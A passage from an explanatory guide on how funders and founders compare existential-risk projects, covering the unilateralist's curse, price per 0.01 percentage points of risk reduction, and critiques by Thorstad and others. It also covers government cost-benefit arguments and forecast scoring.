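The obvious remedy is to talk to the others first. When that is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person ask what she would conclude if she were the only one in favour. In one version of their model, each of two people should act only if her own estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. To set her threshold, a founder needs some idea of how many others could act, which she may not have.

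In one real case, Dickens agrees that past advocacy encouraged people to build AI, but thinks advocates can avoid this by stressing AI's dangers rather than its importance. Some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and he writes that he doesn't understand why. The curse implies that he should find out before recommending more advocacy, since they may know something he doesn't.

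Consultation also has limits, because people who read the same forum tend to make the same mistakes, and asking ten of them may provide little more information than asking two. Requiring everyone's approval can also block good projects. If ten advisers must all approve a project that is as good as the one in the table is bad, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them wrongly objects. A founder should therefore ask advisers for their reasons and make the decision herself.

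Some people reject the worry about acting unilaterally altogether. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support holding back. Many useful things began with one person whom everyone else thought was wrong. The case for consulting others is strongest when a mistake can't be undone. A founder can close a website she shouldn't have started, but she can't take back a published method of attack.

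If nobody is working on an idea, it may also be because others considered it and decided against it. Rethink Priorities kept some of its riskier ideas off its public list and warned that only a few well-placed people should attempt others, such as getting AI companies to coordinate or investigating unsafe biology laboratories. Founders rarely announce the projects they decided not to start, so a newcomer may not know that earlier teams rejected an idea as too dangerous. Grantmakers have often read those teams' applications, and a newcomer can ask one of them in an afternoon.

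## How can projects be compared when their effect on the risk cannot be measured?

A grantmaker with three good applications and money for one has to compare them somehow, although nobody can measure what any of them would do to the risk. The usual starting point is a short calculation:

Risk removed = size of the risk × share of it the project would remove if it worked × chance that it works

Dividing a project's cost by the amount of risk it removes gives the price per unit of risk reduction. People often quote this price per 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000.

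Suppose a $10 million project addresses a hazard that has a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. The project has a 10% chance of removing 0.1% of that risk. On average, it would remove 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000003, or 0.0003 percentage points. Removing 0.01 percentage points would take about 33 such projects and cost about $330 million.

All three inputs are guesses. The true price is $330,000 if each is ten times too low, and a million times as much, $330 billion, if each is ten times too high.

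The three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each is equally likely to be right, ten times too low or ten times too high, and the errors are independent. The price is then between $33 million and $3.3 billion in 19 of the 27 possible combinations. But 73% of the average benefit comes from the one combination in which the project is better than expected on all three inputs, so a funder who relies on the average is relying mostly on a 1 in 27 chance.

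Rethink Priorities (2023) built a cross-cause model, software for comparing work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The model repeatedly draws each input at random from a range and collects the results. Much of the expected value came from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, even for fairly simple short-term projects. Rethink Priorities calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

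### What a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is worth

A price is useful only if the funder knows how much she should be willing to pay. Linch Zhang (2021) asked the Effective Altruism Forum this question in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* and gave his own tentative answer.

| Price per 0.01 percentage points | Zhang's view |
|---|---|
| About $100 million | Fund it, if the estimate is unlikely to change much |
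| About $300 million | Lean towards funding if the chance won't wait, otherwise do more research first |
| About $1 billion | Lean against funding it now, but pay for research and a small start |
| Far above $10 billion | Don't fund it, and usually don't research it in depth |

The invented project is close to the second row. If one input is wrong by a factor of ten, the price becomes $33 million or $3.3 billion, and the advice changes.

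Zhang got the $100 million by working backwards from an unnamed project that people had recently come to think worth funding. One respondent started from Ben Todd's belief that grants from a particular longtermist fund were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as grants for global health. That gave $34 million to $340 million, but the respondent stressed that this was the wrong way to do it. Another gave a gut estimate of $1 billion. These answers are fairly close together, but probably because the respondents shared beliefs about what the movement already funded. Zhang warned in 2022 that his figures weren't robust, and worried that others would build on them.

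Another respondent counted only people alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 700,000 of seven billion people on average. At $5,000 a life, roughly what the best health charities need to save one, that reduction would be worth $3.5 billion. Zhang's limits are lower even though he also cares about future people, partly because longtermist funders didn't have enough money to pay that much. His table therefore describes how to spend a limited budget, and a government with a larger one could reasonably pay more.

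*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) reviews ways to set such thresholds. NunoSempere published it several years after writing it, and said he couldn't produce it today because he was no longer innocent enough to think it worth the effort, given how idiosyncratic funding institutions are.

### Asteroids at three dollars a year of life

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated that a system to stop asteroids large enough to cause extinction would cost about $2.50 for each year of human life saved. This was one of the earliest published estimates of its kind. He guessed that the system would be 50% effective, and assumed that without such an impact humanity would continue for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, with a population of ten billion.

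Matheny's estimate depends most on the assumed length of the future. Counting only forty more years of life for ten billion people would leave 40,000 times fewer years to save, raising the cost per year saved from $2.50 to $100,000. Newberry's *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth objects* later built directly on Matheny's estimate.

A project can save years of life cheaply and still be an expensive way to reduce extinction risk. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* cites a 2010 report's figure of $250 million a year for finding asteroids and testing a way to deflect them. Suppose governments paid that for a century and it halved the risk of extinction from asteroids, which Ord puts at 1 in a million. Under Matheny's assumptions about the future, a year of life would cost about $3, close to his own result. But the $25 billion spent would reduce the risk by only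 0.00005 percentage points. At that rate, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would cost $5 trillion, which is 5,000 times the price at which Zhang already leaned against funding.

Almost anything that might prevent extinction looks cheap per year of life when the calculation includes 16 quadrillion future years. The cost of reducing extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points doesn't include those years, so it's more useful for choosing between projects that all aim to prevent extinction.

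### Three estimates of the same biological risk

Five years before he and Alley published their list of biosecurity projects, Snyder-Beattie worked on a cost-effectiveness estimate for the field. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used this formula:

Cost per year of life = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost, N is the number of extinctions expected in a century, L is the number of years of life that an extinction would destroy, and R is the share of the risk removed. The calculation used $250 billion for C, which is the estimated cost of bringing every country's health system up to international standards and keeping it there for a century. It used 10^16 years for L.

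The paper bases R on a World Bank estimate that such systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. It lowers the figure to 1% for extinction because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design the disease to defeat medical care. The 1% is the paper's own assumption.

For N they tried three methods:

| Source of N | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life | Cost per 0.01 percentage points |
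|---|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Risk of a pandemic from laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |
| Death tolls of past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |

(The last column follows from their figures, but they didn't calculate it.)

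The survey's lower figure is for natural pandemics and its higher figure is for engineered ones. The laboratory estimate assumes that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end in an existential catastrophe, an assumption Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary. The third method starts from a pattern in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. It extends that pattern to attacks that kill five billion people, far beyond anything in the data, and assumes that a tenth of those attacks would lead to extinction.

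N therefore accounts for all of the nearly 13,000-fold spread in the results. When they discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so that the distant future hardly counted, the cost of saving a year of life was $1,300 to $52,000 using the survey. Using the laboratory method, it was $330,000 to $16 million, much more than rich countries normally pay for a year of life through health care. They concluded that society should invest more in preventing the worst cases, but should fund research on the risk before spending large sums.

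None of the prices in the last column comes near Zhang's limits, partly because better hospitals would help prevent extinction only indirectly. Their main benefit is in ordinary epidemics, and this calculation leaves that benefit out. A project aimed at the worst pandemics, such as the respirator stockpile, might do much better per dollar.

### When the project might make things worse

A project can look good even if far-future benefits are ignored. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) describes a model by her colleague Laura Duffy at Rethink Priorities that counted only benefits in the next 120 to 180 years. Projects that removed less than 0.015 percentage points of risk per billion dollars were about as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, and those that removed much more were 10 to 50 times better. That threshold is about $670 million per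 0.01 percentage points, so the invented project, at $330 million, would pass.

Duffy's result depends largely on how much risk a billion dollars removes. According to Clatterbuck, researchers in the field usually say that an effective project removes between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points per billion dollars. The reduction that would match the malaria charity falls within this hundredfold range. These researchers have no measurements to base their estimates on either.

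Duffy also included the chance of doing harm, which the standard calculation ignores. In one of her scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and if it has one, a 55% chance that the effect is good. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the average result is 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 2% of what the project would achieve if it went well. If the harm would be half as large, the average is 6.5%. If good and bad effects are equally large and equally likely, the average is zero, whatever the project costs. For anyone who thinks safety work may have sped up AI development, the chance of harm is the most important number in the calculation.

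### How later dangers shrink the benefit

Thorstad doubts that the risk is high, but he also has an objection for people who think it is. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he points out that a civilisation that survives one danger must still survive the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of protection for a century, but counted a million years of life as the benefit.

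If every century carries the same risk r, civilisation lasts 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. The benefit of a project that lowers the risk only in this century is then:

Years of life gained = reduction in this century's risk × years of life in a century ÷ r

With ten billion people, a century contains 10^12 years of life. The table shows what happens to the lowest and highest prices that Millett and Snyder-Beattie found.

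| Risk in every century | Average length of the future | Lowest price per year of life | Highest price per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, for a million years | 10,000 centuries | $0.125 | $1,600 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | $1.25 | $16,000 |
| 1% | 100 centuries | $12.50 | $160,000 |
| 20% | 5 centuries | $250 | $3.1 million |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. At a continuing risk of 20% a century, which is close to Ord's figure for this one, even the most favourable estimate for biosecurity is worse than that. (Thorstad's own table is slightly too kind to biosecurity, because it prints the survey's lower figure as 0.005 when Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.0005.)

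He separates two mistakes. The first is ignoring the other dangers. Correcting it accounts for most of the change, raising the lowest price from $0.125 to $50 even if the project goes on lowering biological risk in every later century. The second is treating protection for one century as if it lasted for all of them, and correcting that raises the price from $50 to $250.

People who argue that humanity is in great danger may be weakening their own case, because a higher risk also means a shorter expected future to protect. Suppose a project removes 1% of this century's total risk, and every later century has the same risk that this one had before the project. If that risk is 20%, the project removes 0.2 percentage points, and humanity's future lasts five centuries on average. If it is 1%, the project removes only 0.01 points, but the future lasts a hundred centuries on average. In both cases,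 the project adds an average of one year.

The third mistake Thorstad identifies is assuming that future generations will be as large as the Earth can support. If birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born, according to one projection he cites. If the population instead stayed at ten billion for a million years, more than 3,000 times as many people would be born.

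The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. If people get through the next century or two, they might settle other planets or use advanced AI to prevent later catastrophes. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even a small chance of this is enough. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the 20% risk continues and a 1% chance that it vanishes for a million years after this century. The future then lasts, on average, 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 105 centuries rather than five, and the lowest price falls from $250 to about $12.

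This is correct for someone who simply maximises the average outcome, but 100 of those 105 centuries come from the 1% chance. A reader of the reply pointed out that the argument used to require only that the risk be serious and the future large, and now also requires that some technology could end all the other risks. The reader thought many people, including funders, would find this version less attractive, and that hardly any published estimate takes these complications into account.

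The post also argues that any chance of an infinitely good future gives preventing extinction infinite expected value. Another reader replied that every other act would then have infinite expected value too, because that chance remains whatever anyone does. The calculation then can't help anyone choose between options.

Clatterbuck describes how much depends on these assumptions. Another colleague, Arvo Muñoz Morán, combined several scenarios for how the risk might change with several for how the value of civilisation might grow. In these calculations, the future was worth 110 million times more if the danger soon passes and civilisation then spreads through space than if both risk and value stay as they are.

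A funder choosing between a malaria charity and a respirator stockpile has to judge how long the future will last. She doesn't have to if both projects would lower the risk of extinction this century, because the length of the future multiplies both benefits equally and so doesn't affect the comparison. It does matter if one project would last longer than the other, for example if one is a law that a later Congress could repeal in five years.

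### The case for people alive today

The dispute about the far future may matter little for governments. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They use the same method that American officials use for road safety:

1. A set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a national system for finding new pathogens in water, and AI safety research.
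2. The measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
3. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so at least five in nine would die in such a catastrophe. The measures therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average.
4. The Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when it assesses a safety rule, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
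5. Officials count later benefits for less. At a rate of 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

Most of these inputs are official figures or ordinary budget estimates. The figure of 0.1 percentage points in the second step is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement, and the result depends on it. They ask the reader to imagine every way the world might be, given what we know, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one case in 1,000. They think 0.5 percentage points is more realistic.

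The measures would break even if they lowered the risk by 0.062 percentage points. Using mainly Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the total chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% over the decade, so the measures would have to remove about a thirtieth of it. That seems plausible for $400 billion, but if the total is ten times smaller, they would have to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe.

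A good result for the whole set also doesn't justify every measure in it. If half the money bought 95% of the reduction in risk, the other half would cost $200 billion and be worth only about $32 billion.

The argument about pandemics is stronger because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly chance of 1%. Lowering that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

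In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones makes a similar calculation for AI. If officials value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the American economy produces per person in a year. This shows how much it would be worth paying to remove such a risk, but not whether anyone knows how to do so.

By Shulman and Thornley's figures, a government could pay about $65 billion to lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. That is many times what Zhang thinks private donors should pay for the same reduction in existential risk. Donors can save a life for about $5,000 by buying malaria nets, while American officials approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars per life saved. A project that is too expensive for a foundation may therefore still be worth proposing to a government.

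Shulman and Thornley also think that arguments from the far future would justify too much. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000. It concludes that it would be sensible to spend up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the world's annual economic output, to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike. No elected government could follow such advice for long. But Matheny found that ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left.

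Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject refuges because they save few lives for their cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments build them to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy based on concern for the far future would. That is easier to believe for pandemics, where the same measures protect both people alive today and future generations, than for the recovery of civilisation after a collapse.

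### Choosing with loose numbers

Comparisons are most reliable between projects that address the same hazard in similar ways, because many of the guesses cancel out. For example, two plans to stockpile respirators depend on the same chance of a severe pandemic and about the same willingness among workers to wear the equipment. A funder can compare the plans by checking the equipment's price and testing how long it lasts in storage.

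Clatterbuck gives a rougher ranking, which she calls speculative, of three kinds of work on pandemics. Protective equipment and air filters have modest benefits but are very unlikely to backfire, and they help even if no extreme pandemic comes. Technology for making new vaccines quickly could do more good but might also help people engineer viruses. Searching for dangerous viruses or creating them in a laboratory might do the most good but could also cause an extreme pandemic. Someone can accept this ranking without putting a number on the risk of extinction.

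Comparing projects across hazards is harder, and the project with the vaguest estimate often looks best. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* discusses the difficulty of comparing estimates when some are much more uncertain than others, and gives reasons to put less weight on estimates about the distant future. Suppose projects typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, and an estimate puts one project at 100 times the average. The best guess is that the project is at 10 times the average if such estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, but only 2.5 times if they are typically wrong by a factor of 100.

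A funder can also work out which guess she should try to improve by varying one input at a time and seeing whether her decision changes. Suppose the invented project concerns respirators, and she will pay up to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in risk.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Price across that range | How to learn more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | 3% | 1.5% to 6% | $670 million to $170 million | Hard to improve at any cost |
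| Share removed if it works | 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.5% | $3.3 billion to $67 million | Drills at a few power stations |
| Chance that it works | 10% | 2% to 30% | $1.7 billion to $110 million | A small trial, and talks with the health ministry |

She would fund the project at either end of the range of risk estimates, so arguing about the size of the risk would waste her time. The share of the risk that the project would remove matters most, and she could learn something about it from the drills.

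She can also pay in stages. Suppose the first $500,000 of the $10 million buys a trial that passes every project that would work and half of those that wouldn't. A project with a 10% chance of success then has a 55% chance of passing. On average she spends $0.5 million + 0.55 × $9.5 million, or about $5.7 million, for the same expected reduction in risk, so the price falls from $330 million to $190 million. A perfect trial would lower it to about $48 million. This is why Zhang's advice to fund a small start for projects priced at about $1 billion makes sense. Staging is less useful when the trial can test only the easy steps, or when waiting for it takes most of the time available.

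Finally, applicants can forecast their own intermediate outcomes, and the funder can score the forecasts later. A standard method is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an applicant makes ten forecasts, such as "three DNA suppliers will install our software by June", and gives each an 80% chance. Six come true. His Brier score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would get by answering 50% every time. If the things he rates at 80% usually happen about 60% of the time, a six-step plan with each step rated at 80% has about a 5% chance of success, compared with the 26% his own figures imply. Ten forecasts are too few to be sure of this, so the funder should keep scoring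 him over several grants.

Forecasters can also be wrong together. Shulman and Thornley mention a group that predicted in August 2021 how well AI would do on four tests by the following June. Two of the results fell outside the ranges the group had given a 90% chance. If the errors were independent, a well-calibrated group would do that badly only about 5% of the time. They probably weren't independent, since faster progress in AI raises scores on several tests at once.

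Scoring works for any step that happens within a few years, such as a supplier installing software or a ministry signing a contract, but it can't check the last step, which is whether the safeguard lowers the risk of extinction.
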